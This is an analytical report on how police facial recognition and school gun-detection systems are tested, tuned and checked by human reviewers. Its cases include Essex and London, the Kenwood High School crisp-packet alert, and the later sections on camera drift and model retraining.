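The definition has a weakness, because a setting could pass even if one group's false alert rate were many times another's. A police force may reasonably accept this when the higher rate is tiny, but it should publish both rates so that the public can judge.

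Essex's lists average about 2,000 images, close to the size in the table's bottom row, so the Laboratory's criteria would have allowed a threshold of 50. The Cambridge researchers recommended a threshold below 55 to find more people. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told the force not to go below 50 without an exceptional need to find people. He also advised against going above 55, because the system would miss dangerous offenders more often. He said the force could use 51, but that an extra 1.7 per cent of identifications was "not necessarily worth" 0.23 per cent more false alarms.

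His figure for false alarms appears to come from the list of 180,000 images. With a list of 2,000, lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would add about one false alert for every 39,000 faces. If 20,000 people passed each day, including ten on the list, the lower threshold would find about one more wanted person and produce about three more false alerts over six days. His advice still looks reasonable for a short list, but this calculation is based on the Laboratory's images. If many genuine matches in Essex score just below 55, as seemed possible from the Southend replay, a lower threshold would find more people than he assumed.

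Essex Police stopped deployments on 26 August 2025 and has given two compatible reasons. Its equality assessment links the pause to three false alerts in nine days. In Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, a spokesperson attributed it to the potential bias found in the Cambridge study. The public learned of the pause only the following March, from the Information Commissioner's audit.

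The first of the three false alerts involved a tiny image file that the system should have rejected. The second had a score of 55.19, just above the threshold. The third involved a side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46, too high for any of the thresholds under discussion to have prevented it. The Laboratory saw no false alerts above 61, but all its reference photographs of volunteers were fresh and taken from the front, and its other images were custody photographs. The force has since set the system to reject any reference photograph in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide, but this would not exclude a large, sharp photograph taken from the side.

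Big Brother Watch objects that Essex Police scanned 2.5 million people with a system the force "had not even tested". The force had run its own test, but it scanned most of those people before anyone independent had measured how the system performed on different groups in Essex. Deployments resumed in April 2026 at the old threshold of 55. Essex Police say they did not favour one study over the other, but they kept the threshold that the Laboratory had found equitable instead of lowering it as Cambridge recommended.

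The force's website now gives the chance of a false alert as "less than 0.2%", which it equates with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2 per cent is one in 500. The website's two figures come from tests with 180,000 and 1,800 images.

### Eight of ten false alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police's statement that eight black people among ten false alerts is "not statistically significant", quoted by the BBC, depends on a baseline: the share of false alerts that would fall on black people if the software treated everybody alike. If that share is *p* and the alerts are independent, the chance of eight or more out of ten is

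45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

| Baseline share of black people | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the force's statement is right if the baseline is about 50 per cent or higher and wrong if it is 40 per cent. With a two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, the threshold is about 44 per cent. The force did not give a baseline in the statement the BBC quoted.

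Black people's share of false alerts is better compared with their share of passers-by than with their share of London's population, because the cameras are placed on particular streets. The makeup of the watchlist also matters. Suppose 30 per cent of passers-by and 60 per cent of the people on the list are black, everyone else belongs to one other group, and the software confuses people only within their own group. Black people would then account for 39 per cent of the false alerts even if the software were equally accurate for both groups.

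Unequal results between demographic groups can come from the choice of streets or the watchlist instead of the algorithm. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, argues that police use the technology disproportionately against black people and other ethnic minorities. A test of the software alone could not refute this claim. A police force needs to know the cause of an unequal result, because new software will not correct a biased watchlist.

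Ten alerts are also too few to provide much reassurance. If the baseline were 40 per cent and the software wrongly flagged black people at twice the rate of others, eight or more of ten false alerts would be for black people only about 13 per cent of the time, so a difference of that size would usually go undetected.

Other tests give some reason to suspect racial bias in London's live system. The Laboratory found that the NEC software produced significantly more false alerts for black people at thresholds of 0.58 and below, according to ID Tech Wire. For the software used for retrospective searches of the Police National Database, the Laboratory measured false-positive rates of 5.5 per cent for black subjects and 0.04 per cent for white ones, as DIGIT reports. Neither result proves bias in the live system, which now uses a stricter threshold of 0.64. The force could provide better evidence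 by publishing the ethnicity of everyone wrongly flagged each year, along with estimates of the ethnic make-up of passers-by and of the watchlist.

### A test protocol

A force can combine a live test with a replay and avoid the main weaknesses of both. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. **Fix the system and the pass mark.** Record the software version, threshold, cameras, lenses and minimum face sizes. Before anybody walks, write down the lowest acceptable TPIR, the highest acceptable FPIR and the largest acceptable difference between groups. An outside body should approve the plan, because police trials often lack rigorous oversight, as the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* describes.
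2. **Recruit enough people.** More volunteers help more than extra walks by the same ones. If results vary between people as much as in the Laboratory's test, about 50 volunteers in each group give a four-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point difference in TPIR. A system that misses half of all passes may need 150 or more in each group.
3. **Use realistic photographs.** Enrol each volunteer once with a fresh custody-style picture and once with an older or poorer one of the kind on real watchlists. Run the two lists separately, and keep both apart from the police watchlist.
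4. **Vary the walks.** Give volunteers cards drawn at random: walk normally, look at a phone, wear a hood, or walk behind somebody taller. Include rain, low sun and darkness if the force will deploy in them. Spread the test over at least five days, since results on Oxford Street changed so much within ten.
5. **Log every pass independently.** Scan badges before and after each walk, and have an observer note whether the volunteer entered the zone. Count people who go round it separately. *Predicting Success of Live Facial Recognition Operational Deployments* (2024) models how the positions of the van, the cameras and the warning sign affect a wanted person's chance of entering the zone, and a force can compare its own counts with such a model.
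6. **Report two stages.** Publish the share of walks that gave the software a usable face and the share of those faces it matched. Multiplying them gives the overall TPIR. If the first share is low, move the cameras. If the second is low, look at the photographs, the threshold and the software.
7. **Measure false alerts by replay.** Confirming an FPIR below 1 in 5,700 would take about 17,000 live passes without a false alert. Recordings of 4,000 passes checked against 180,000 images involve as many comparisons as 400,000 passes against 1,800. They still contain only the volunteers' faces, so report how many different people set off alerts.
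8. **Choose the threshold from the force's own curve.** Plot TPIR and FPIR for each group at every threshold, scale the false alerts to the longest watchlist the force will use, and convert both rates into people per deployment. Then check the chosen setting with volunteers who took no part in the first test.
9. **Publish the counts.** Give the numbers of people, passes, matches and false alerts for each group, with margins of error that allow for repeated walks. Keep the footage, with the volunteers' consent, so that testers can rerun it whenever the supplier updates the software.

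## Checking an alert before anyone is stopped

Staff have little time to recognise a false alert, because a person walking at 1.4 metres a second is 84 metres away after a minute. The operator's screen usually shows the two pictures being compared, the match score and the reason the police want the person. In London a trained operator watches the feed, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) of the Thompson case. An Engagement Officer then assesses whether the match is "viable", according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

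Forensic examiners compare two faces one feature at a time, including the ears, nostrils, scars and moles. They give little weight to hair or expression because these change. An officer checking an alert on a phone on a busy pavement can make only a hurried version of this comparison before deciding whether to approach the person.

An officer in England or Wales may ask anybody questions, but a person on foot usually has no duty to answer or to show identification. The officer needs a separate legal power to insist on either. An officer may arrest someone on reasonable suspicion of an offence if the arrest is necessary, for example to establish a name. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 also allows an officer to take a suspect's fingerprints without consent if the officer cannot readily establish the suspect's name or has good reason to doubt it. An alert does not create any of these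 powers, though it may contribute to reasonable suspicion. That suspicion should weaken once the person produces good evidence of being someone else.

### How well people match strangers' faces

People can recognise friends even in very poor photographs but are less accurate with strangers, though they tend to assume they are equally good at both. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which Mike Burton, David White and Allan McNeill published in 2010, people look at two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. Both pictures are sharp, well lit and taken from the front within minutes of each other. On the full set of 168 pairs, 300 people averaged 90 per cent, where guessing would score 50. On a short version of the 40 hardest pairs, the average was 81 per cent, and individual scores ranged from near chance to perfect.

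Checking a face match is harder when software has picked the match, because the people it wrongly flags look like the person being sought. In 2015, White and colleagues tested people on lists of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a large database of passport photographs. The participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces.

Comparing faces every day does not seem to make people much better at it. In a 2014 experiment by White and colleagues, Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They were no more accurate than students, and long-serving officers did no better than new ones. Passport staff also did no better than students on the candidate lists, but highly trained facial examiners outscored both groups by 20 percentage points.

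Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found a similar advantage in 2018, when they gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of faces. They scored each person by the chance of rating a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.93 for forensic facial examiners, 0.83 for "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural talent for faces, and 0.68 for students. However, the students had 30 seconds a pair, while the examiners could use their usual tools and had up to three months, far longer than officers in a police van have to check an alert.

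Reviewers with long specialist practice do better, but there is little evidence that short courses help. Alice Towler and colleagues tested four professional courses in 2019. They found very weak evidence that courses of an hour or half a day improved accuracy, and weak evidence of a modest gain from three-day courses. A force would probably gain more from testing its staff and giving the job to those who score best than from sending reviewers on a short course.

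### How a computer's suggestion changes the answer

An alert gives the person checking it a probable answer, which participants in these tests did not have, apart from those given candidate lists. In 2018 Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann showed people pairs of faces already labelled "same" or "different", as if by an automated system. Most labels were right, but in all three experiments accuracy fell on the pairs with wrong labels.

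John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020) tested more than 300 volunteers to find out why. The labels changed how much resemblance people required before calling a pair a match, by about one step on the response scale, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from others. The effect was the same whether volunteers were told the label came from a computer or another person, even though they said they trusted humans less.

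Rare errors are also easy to miss. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger (2014) found that people missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches made up a tenth of the pairs than when they made up half. Letting people correct their answers or look again did not remove the effect.

Laziness alone does not explain this deference, as arithmetic shows. Suppose a reviewer judges 90 per cent of all pairs correctly and receives 100 alerts.

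| | System with 98% precision | System with 20% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 98 | 20 |
| Correct alerts the reviewer dismisses | About 10 | 2 |
| False alerts the reviewer catches | 1.8 of 2 | 72 of 80 |
| Precision after the check | 99.8% | 69% |

With the less precise system, the reviewer removes most of the errors and lets few wanted people go. With the more precise one, a reviewer who accepts every alert is right 98 times out of 100. A reviewer who relies on their own comparison of the faces is right 90 times, and lets about ten wanted people go to spare two innocent ones. Staff who work with such a system will soon learn to trust it. Comparing the faces again helps less as precision improves, so the check has to use evidence other than the face.

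In the trials of 2018 and 2019, officers used a much less precise system. Researchers sat in the control rooms for six deployments. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) reports that officers dismissed 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible and lost another four people in the crowd. They made 22 stops, 14 of them mistaken. If all 16 dismissals were right, the officers caught about half of the false alerts before approaching anyone. They did not accept every alert automatically, but their checks caught far fewer errors than the public might assume. The report describes a "presumption to intervene".

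They also saw officers stop people whom the software had matched correctly but whose watchlist entry was out of date because the courts had already dealt with the serious offence.

### The stop near London Bridge

On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's software matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that supports young people affected by violence, to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. Thompson has called the stop "intimidating" and "aggressive", according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, and told the court it left him afraid of being wrongly identified again. The court later upheld the force's revised policy, which the force introduced after the stop.

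Brothers can look so alike that even a careful comparison may not separate them. Once Thompson said he was somebody else, the useful evidence was a name, a document or a call to the control room. His brother, the man on the list, was on bail for a suspected offence of "inflicting grievous bodily harm on him", apparently meaning Thompson, according to a passage from the judgment quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *JR of Met’s Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed*. If so, the case papers presumably named Thompson as the alleged victim, and the officers could have learned from a quick look at them that the man on their list had a brother.

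The officers demanded fingerprints, which would also have shown whether the match was correct. But this left Thompson to disprove the match, and the officers treated his refusal as a reason to go further. That is a poor response to a doubtful alert, because an innocent person has as much reason to refuse as a guilty one.

### People wrongly flagged in London and Western Australia

Most people whom the cameras wrongly flag have an easier time than Thompson did. Thames Gazette reported that the Metropolitan Police counted ten such people in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. The ten do not include Thompson, whose stop came earlier.

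Western Australia's police commissioner said that all nine false alerts in the force's trial led to an interaction in which officers asked the person "relevant questions" (the Guardian, cited in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial*, 2026). None of the nine people was arrested or complained. Taken literally, the commissioner's account means that no officer recognised any of the nine mistakes on the screen. The count of nine may exclude alerts that staff dismissed at once, but there cannot have been many. The arrests, contacts with registered sex offenders, welfare checks and nine mistakes account for 287 of the trial's 292 alerts, leaving five if the force counted nobody twice.

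These records are reassuring about arrests, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of the check, because a conversation in the street exposed the mistake in at least 15 of the 19 cases. The burden of being stopped and supplying the evidence fell on the wrongly flagged person. The absence of complaints is weak evidence that the stops did little harm, because someone released after a few minutes may not know that software caused the stop, or may not think a complaint worth the trouble.

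### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside with friends after football practice on 20 October 2025. He told Griffin (2025) that he had finished a bag of crisps and put the empty bag in his pocket. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which analyses footage from the school's ordinary security cameras, raised an alert. The students' lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent.

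The company's own monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*. The rest of the sequence comes mainly from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The alert reached the school system |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
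| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

By Allen's account, officers handcuffed him and searched him at gunpoint. They found the crisp packet. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that he and three teammates filed a lawsuit in November 2026, alleging that at least six police cars came and that officers ordered all four to their knees. No court has tested these claims.

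The first human review failed, but in the second, the people responsible for assessing the alert correctly cancelled it within two minutes. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes later, because the cancellation could not stop anyone who had already seen the alert from acting on it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police, The Baltimore Banner reported.

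Baltimore County Public Schools said the principal received the alert only "for awareness purposes". She opened the link in the text message, paused the video and enlarged it. The Inspector General found that doing this on a phone could cause a user to overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she had also tried to contact safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. The lawsuit alleges that she sent the school's officer a screenshot, which would not show whether the alert had since been cancelled.

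The report also sounded more certain each time it was passed on. Three officials had rejected an alert about a possible gun, but it became an alert from the principal and then a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The officers who drew their guns were responding to that last version. Nobody between the principal and the patrol cars seems to have checked whether the alert was still active, although a member of the same police force had helped to cancel it. The police defended the officers' actions and pointed to the principal's call, according to a Baltimore Sun report carried by ArcaMax.

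It is not entirely clear what the software reacted to. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and "the way it was being held", according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. The Inspector General put more weight on the position and angle of Allen's hand. The Inspector General also found no bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race. But a detector with no information about race can still make more mistakes with some skin tones or clothes, and only a test would show whether this one does. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

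The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use the company's app instead of text messages, and training twice a year. The first two would do more than the training because they work even when a principal is tired or new. A simpler safeguard would be to give each alert a number and require the police dispatcher to look it up before sending anyone. According to *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students want a court to bar the system until the county has procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

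### Alarm fatigue

People who review gun detection alerts face the opposite pressure from those who review London's facial recognition alerts, because almost every gun alert is harmless. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software flagged in Baltimore County, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the schools needed the police. At those rates, if the software flagged 10,000 objects, the schools would receive 400 alerts and fewer than four would need the police. The lawsuit calls the rest false positives, though some were replica guns or objects that deserved a second look.

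Staff who receive many such alerts tend to respond more slowly, look less carefully or stop looking. This is alarm fatigue, a problem long familiar from hospital wards full of beeping monitors. The workload itself is easy to estimate:

minutes of checking = alerts per shift × minutes per alert

The table applies this to one reviewer working an eight-hour (480-minute) shift. The alert rates come from the Western Australian trial, the hypothetical fight detector with 86 false alerts per camera per day, and the Cannes film festival. The checking times are assumptions.

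| System | Alerts per shift | Minutes per alert | Minutes of checking | Share of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition van | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2% |
| Fight detector on ten cameras | 287 | 1 | 287 | 60% |
| Cannes, 17 cameras | 954 | 1 | 954 | 199% |

The Cannes load is impossible for one person, and the officers there left almost a third of the alarms unhandled. The 60 per cent load looks manageable but is not, because alerts do not arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes *s* minutes, the average wait before a check begins is

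*ρ* × *s* ÷ (2 × (1 − *ρ*))

where *ρ* is the share of the shift spent checking. At 60 per cent the average alert waits 45 seconds, and at 90 per cent it waits four and a half minutes. For one-minute checks to begin within 15 seconds on average, the reviewer can spend no more than a third of the shift on them, or about 160 checks. A reviewer who also answers the radio can handle fewer.

When reviewers have more than that load, the operator can raise the threshold, drop a target or hire more reviewers. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder does not work.

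### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Police forces and vendors answer many objections by saying that a human checks every alert. This is usually the procedure, and the absence of arrests from false alerts in London and Western Australia suggests that it does some good. But at Kenwood, at least five people in three organisations handled the alert before the police set off, and Omnilert said afterwards that the process had "functioned as intended", according to the complaint.

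A reviewer also sees only what the software flags. A student wounded in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's handgun. A reviewer could not have corrected the error because there was no alert to review.

Reviewing an alert is a meaningful check if the reviewer has enough time, some evidence besides the software's output, the authority to dismiss the alert, and a duty to record the reasons for the decision. An auditor can look for each of these in the operator's records.

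| Condition | In practice | Signs that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Staffing keeps the queue short | Decisions within a second or two, or dozens of alerts closed together at the end of a shift |
| Independent evidence | The reviewer compares the faces before seeing the score, and a second person judges without knowing the first answer | Records that cite only the score; second reviewers who never disagree |
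| Authority to dismiss | A cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert and binds them | Stops or police calls after a cancellation |
| Recorded reasons | The reviewer notes what matched or did not before anyone acts | Blank or identical entries, or entries written after the stop |

The check in the third row would have caught the weakness in Baltimore County before October 2025. An auditor could have searched the police call log for the half hour after each cancelled alert. The auditor could also have asked who attended the training, since the Inspector General found no attendance logs to show that it took place.

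A low dismissal rate proves little on its own, because a very precise system produces few errors to dismiss. To test whether reviewers would notice an error, a supervisor can insert alerts that pair a volunteer with a lookalike, and intercept any accepted ones before an officer acts on them. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. If they dismiss 29 test alerts in a row, the force can be about 95 per cent confident that they would accept no more than one such lookalike in ten. If they accept most of the test alerts, the review is not working as a check.

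## Keeping the system reliable after installation

Reviewers can check only the alerts they receive, and they receive fewer correct ones if the software becomes less accurate. Accuracy can fall even if nobody changes a setting, because the model isn't updated as the street changes.

### Why accuracy falls after launch

A video analytics system's accuracy can change with the time of day and the season. *Enhancing Video Analytics Accuracy via Real-time Automated Camera Parameter Tuning* (2021) describes a 24-hour test of a person detector on video from fixed cameras outside airports and baseball stadiums. With the cameras on their default settings, average accuracy varied by up to 38 per cent between four periods of the day. A system that passed its tests in June has to work in the dark for many more hours in December, when people also wear hoods and scarves and rain settles on the lens.

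Other changes build up slowly, such as dirt on the camera's cover or a tree growing into view. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) reports gradual change of this kind in images from fixed wildlife cameras. The background hardly changed between one sunrise and sunset, but it changed noticeably over longer periods, and an older model's accuracy fell. The loss was greater by day than at night, when the background is mostly uniform.

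Video analytics can fail as soon as somebody moves or adjusts the camera. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic-science body, says that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. An image 1,920 pixels wide has 80 pixels between the eyes if the camera's view is about 1.5 metres across. If a technician widens the view to 3 metres to take in more of the pavement, the figure drops to 41.

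The people and objects in view change too. *DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists new vehicle designs and road hazards among the causes of drift. A festival or a new school can bring crowds unlike those in the training images.

A drop in accuracy is not always a sign of drift. In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating, and what can we do* (2022), researchers pointed two camera models at an unchanging scene, with no compression or flickering light. A detector's accuracy still fluctuated by up to 13.1 per cent with one camera and 4.4 per cent with the other, and the researchers suspected a cause inside the cameras. Operators should therefore compare accuracy averaged over hours or days rather than from minute to minute.

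Engineers make edge models small by specialising and compressing them, which also makes the models more prone to drift. According to Microsoft's *Don’t let data drift derail edge compute machine learning models*, these methods can cut an object detector's computing and memory needs by a factor of 96. But a model specialised for one camera needs to learn only that camera's usual scenes, so it loses accuracy when they change, by up to 22 per cent according to Microsoft. *Towards Automatic Model Specialization for Edge Video Analytics* (2021) points out that a model does not drift at nightfall if it is large enough and has learned from examples covering the whole day.

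### Retraining on a shared edge computer

One remedy is to keep retraining the small model on recent footage from its own camera. Engineers call this continuous learning, and it usually runs as a cycle:

1. **Sample.** The edge computer saves a small share of recent frames.
2. **Label.** A larger "teacher" model, too slow to analyse every live frame, marks the objects in them.
3. **Retrain.** Short trial runs help to choose the training settings, and the small model then learns from the new labels.
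4. **Compare.** The old and new models both analyse labelled frames that neither has trained on.
5. **Replace.** The new model takes over if it does better, and the operator keeps the old one in case of trouble.

The comparison needs some frames that people have labelled, because a small model that copies its teacher's mistakes will score well when it is measured against the teacher's labels. The saved frames also show members of the public, so the retention policy has to cover these frames and set a date for deleting them.

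Ryu and colleagues report that labelling, trial runs and retraining take 3.3 to 9 times as much computing as the live analysis. If live analysis takes 20 per cent of an edge computer's capacity, the extra work would take 66 to 180 per cent, which at the upper end is more than the computer has. Retraining on a fixed timetable wastes computing when little has changed. Retraining only after drift requires a way to detect drift. Sela and colleagues found that a model's own confidence often tracks accuracy only weakly, which makes it a poor way to do so.

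Retraining takes computing capacity from live analysis, so accuracy falls at first in the hope that it will rise later. Ekya, a system from Microsoft and two American universities, was designed mainly to share the computer between the two tasks. It runs brief trials to estimate which cameras' models most need retraining and divides the computer's time accordingly. *Ekya* (Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports an accuracy gain 29 per cent higher than that of a simpler scheduler, which needed four times as many graphics chips to reach the same accuracy. *RECL* (Khani, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor that also reuses old models, so a model trained in one rainy week can be the starting point for the next.

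### Retraining cameras in groups

Ekya and RECL retrain a separate model for each camera, even if the same rainstorm affects ten cameras on one square. ECCO, published in December 2025, retrains one model for a group of cameras that are drifting in the same way. When a camera reports drift, the server looks for nearby cameras that reported it at about the same time. It tests their shared model on a few of the new camera's frames and adds the camera to the group if that model does at least as well as the camera's own. The server repeats this check at intervals. In one simulated test with cameras on three vehicles, the server removed a camera from the group after its vehicle left the others and entered a tunnel.

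*ECCO* (He, Kossmann and colleagues, 2025) tested its system on traffic cameras at city junctions, on drone footage and in a driving simulator. It compared the system with Ekya, RECL and a basic scheme that gave every camera an equal share of the computing power. With the same computing power and bandwidth, ECCO raised the accuracy score by 6.7 to 16.6 per cent for detecting objects and by 9.3 to 18.1 per cent for tracing their outlines. In the simulator, it supported 3.3 times as many cameras as RECL, the best rival, at similar accuracy.

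The main comparison used only six real traffic cameras, and the server had five powerful graphics cards, far more than a roadside cabinet usually holds. The benefit of group retraining depends on the cameras having similar views. In a simulated downpour, it improved accuracy by up to 11.9 per cent for three cameras with overlapping views, but helped little when their views had almost nothing in common. A city would gain most where several cameras cover one junction or square.

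Sharing can also starve an isolated camera. Suppose the same amount of computing raises accuracy by 10 points for a group of four cameras or by 15 points for a camera on its own. A scheduler that adds up the gains counts 4 × 10 = 40 against 15 and keeps choosing the group. In a test with four drones, RECL's scheduling rule left the lone drone up to 23 points behind the group of three. ECCO instead tries to maximise

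*α* × average accuracy + accuracy of the worst group

where *α* sets the balance between the two. For public safety the second term matters, because the camera with no neighbours may be the one watching an unlit footpath.

### When a better average hides a worse danger

An average can conceal a failure within one camera as well as between cameras. Suppose a camera watches the road to a low railway bridge and warns drivers of trucks, which may be too tall to pass. The operator retrains the model and compares it with the old one on a month of traffic:

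| | Number in a month | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 9,000 | 8,100 (90%) | 8,730 (97%) |
| Bicycles | 900 | 720 (80%) | 720 (80%) |
| Trucks | 100 | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| All | 10,000 | 8,900 (89%) | 9,500 (95%) |

The new model is much better by the usual measure, so a system that compares models automatically would install it, but it misses 50 trucks a month instead of 20. This can easily happen because cars outnumber trucks by 90 to 1, so a model that labels every doubtful vehicle a car will usually be right. Averaging the three percentages equally would have revealed the problem, because that average falls from 83 to 76.

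The operator of this bridge should reject any new model that finds fewer trucks than the current one, even if its average accuracy is higher. Checking this requires a stored set of truck pictures from this camera, taken by day and night, with labels that people have checked. A fresh hour of video is not enough, because at 100 trucks a month it usually contains none.

DIALER, from October 2026, addresses this weakness without retraining on live footage. It starts with DINOv3-S, a compact model already trained on about 1.7 billion images, and leaves it unchanged. Ryu and colleagues tested DIALER on pictures of single objects cut from four collections of driving video, and compared it with Ekya, RECL and two other retraining systems. DIALER was up to 16 per cent more accurate and used 47 to 89 per cent less graphics-chip time. The retraining systems used ResNet18, an older model, so part of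 the gain may come from the newer model rather than from avoiding retraining.

DINOv3-S identified 88.8 per cent of all objects correctly, including 98.4 per cent of cars but only 53.8 per cent of trucks. It labelled 41 per cent of trucks as cars, but only 0.5 per cent of cars as trucks. Because the errors follow a pattern, engineers can prepare for them before installation. DIALER uses public pictures to find the pairs of classes that the model most often confuses, and trains a small correction for each pair. When the live system is unsure that a vehicle is a car, it applies the correction for cars and trucks. If time remains before a one-second deadline, larger models re-examine the picture.

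Accuracy on the four rare classes (bicycles, motorcycles, buses and trucks) rose from 61 to about 75 per cent. Accuracy on trucks rose to about 72.5 per cent, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first, cheapest step. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on cars and 0.4 on people. The system still misclassified more than a quarter of trucks, which would be too many for the bridge.

The corrections also run only in spare processing time, so with fourteen video streams on one graphics card, hardly any of the gain remained. On a smaller edge computer, a Jetson Orin NX, the basic model could keep up with only two streams. Ryu and colleagues accept that retraining is still useful when new kinds of object appear or the scene changes so much that the prepared corrections no longer fit. An operator might therefore use a general model with corrections on ordinary days and retrain only after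 a lasting change, such as a rebuilt junction.

### A blind camera and a quiet street

A camera with a spider's web over its lens produces no alerts, and neither does a working camera on an empty street, so the control room's screen looks the same in both cases. The blocked camera's silent failure can last for months if the target is rare, because nobody expects an alert on any particular day.

London's 2026 table lists two deployments with no alerts: Leytonstone on 5 August, with an estimated 1,699 faces, and Shoreditch on 21 August, with 2,953. The whole table averages about one alert for every 1,600 faces. At that rate, a working system would raise no alerts about one time in three for a crowd the size of Leytonstone's, and about one time in six for a crowd the size of Shoreditch's. So if the face counts are right, neither result is evidence of a fault.

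The face counts also need checking. On 1 June the system detected about 1,130 faces an hour at the same junction in Leytonstone and raised seven alerts. On 5 August it detected about 410 faces an hour. The street may have been quieter in the summer holidays, or the van may have stood in a worse spot. If the cameras missed most of the people walking past, that would also explain the lack of alerts.

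Larger drops elsewhere in the Metropolitan Police table show how to use the two counts together. The duration of each pair of deployments was similar:

| Place | Date in 2026 | Faces seen | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooting Broadway | 26 March | 26,478 | 15 |
| Tooting Broadway | 22 September | 6,676 | 11 |
| Wood Green | 18 March | 31,360 | 22 |
| Wood Green | 16 September | 4,324 | 15 |

If the cameras had just missed most of the crowd, alerts should have fallen in proportion, to about four in Tooting and three in Wood Green, but they fell much less. The force may have changed how it estimates the number of faces, or more wanted people may have happened to pass in September, but the table doesn't include a reason. If the method did change, false alert rates per face from before and after are not comparable.

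An operator can separate these explanations by running several checks:

| Check | How to do it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Faces or objects per hour | Compare with the same place, weekday and hours, and investigate a fall of more than half | A slow decline that becomes the new normal |
| Known test subjects | Put staff on a test watchlist and have them walk past at the start and end of each deployment | Problems that affect only some groups or kinds of photograph |
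| Manual count | Have someone count passers-by for ten minutes and match them to the software's detections | Rare targets that do not appear in those ten minutes |
| Reference picture | Compare today's view with one taken at installation | Changes in the software |

Five test walks are enough to reveal that a system has stopped working. A system that normally finds 89 per cent of people on the watchlist would miss all five walks only about once in 60,000 times, and one that finds 51 per cent, the rate measured in Chelmsford, would do so about 3 per cent of the time. Five walks cannot reveal a fall from 89 to 70 per cent, but a hundred walks logged over several weeks probably would. Systems that detect events need staged events, such as a member of staff stepping into a forbidden zone once a month.

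The observer doing the manual count has to match people one by one, because missed people and double counts can cancel out in the totals.

Software can also check whether somebody has turned, covered or defocused a camera. *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (2023) describes this as looking for sudden changes in image measurements over time, and notes that changing light and weather often cause many false alarms outdoors. An international airport can have 3,000 cameras, so one false alarm per camera each month would give staff about 100 to check every day. The operator therefore has to test this detector as carefully as any other.

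### Supplier updates and old thresholds

Police forces normally receive new versions of face recognition software from the supplier rather than retraining it themselves, and an update can suddenly change what a match score means. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software, each 3.5-point drop in the threshold roughly doubled the number of false alerts. If an update raised every score by 3.5 points and the force kept its threshold of 55, false alerts would also roughly double. If the update lowered every score by 8 points, a threshold of 55 would be equivalent to 63 on the old version. The system would then find about 83 per cent of wanted people instead of 89, and officers would notice only that there were fewer alerts.

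A real update may raise scores for some groups and lower them for others. Essex Police say their supplier is working on further changes to the algorithm. The threshold of 55 needs new evidence to support it after each change, even if the change is an improvement.

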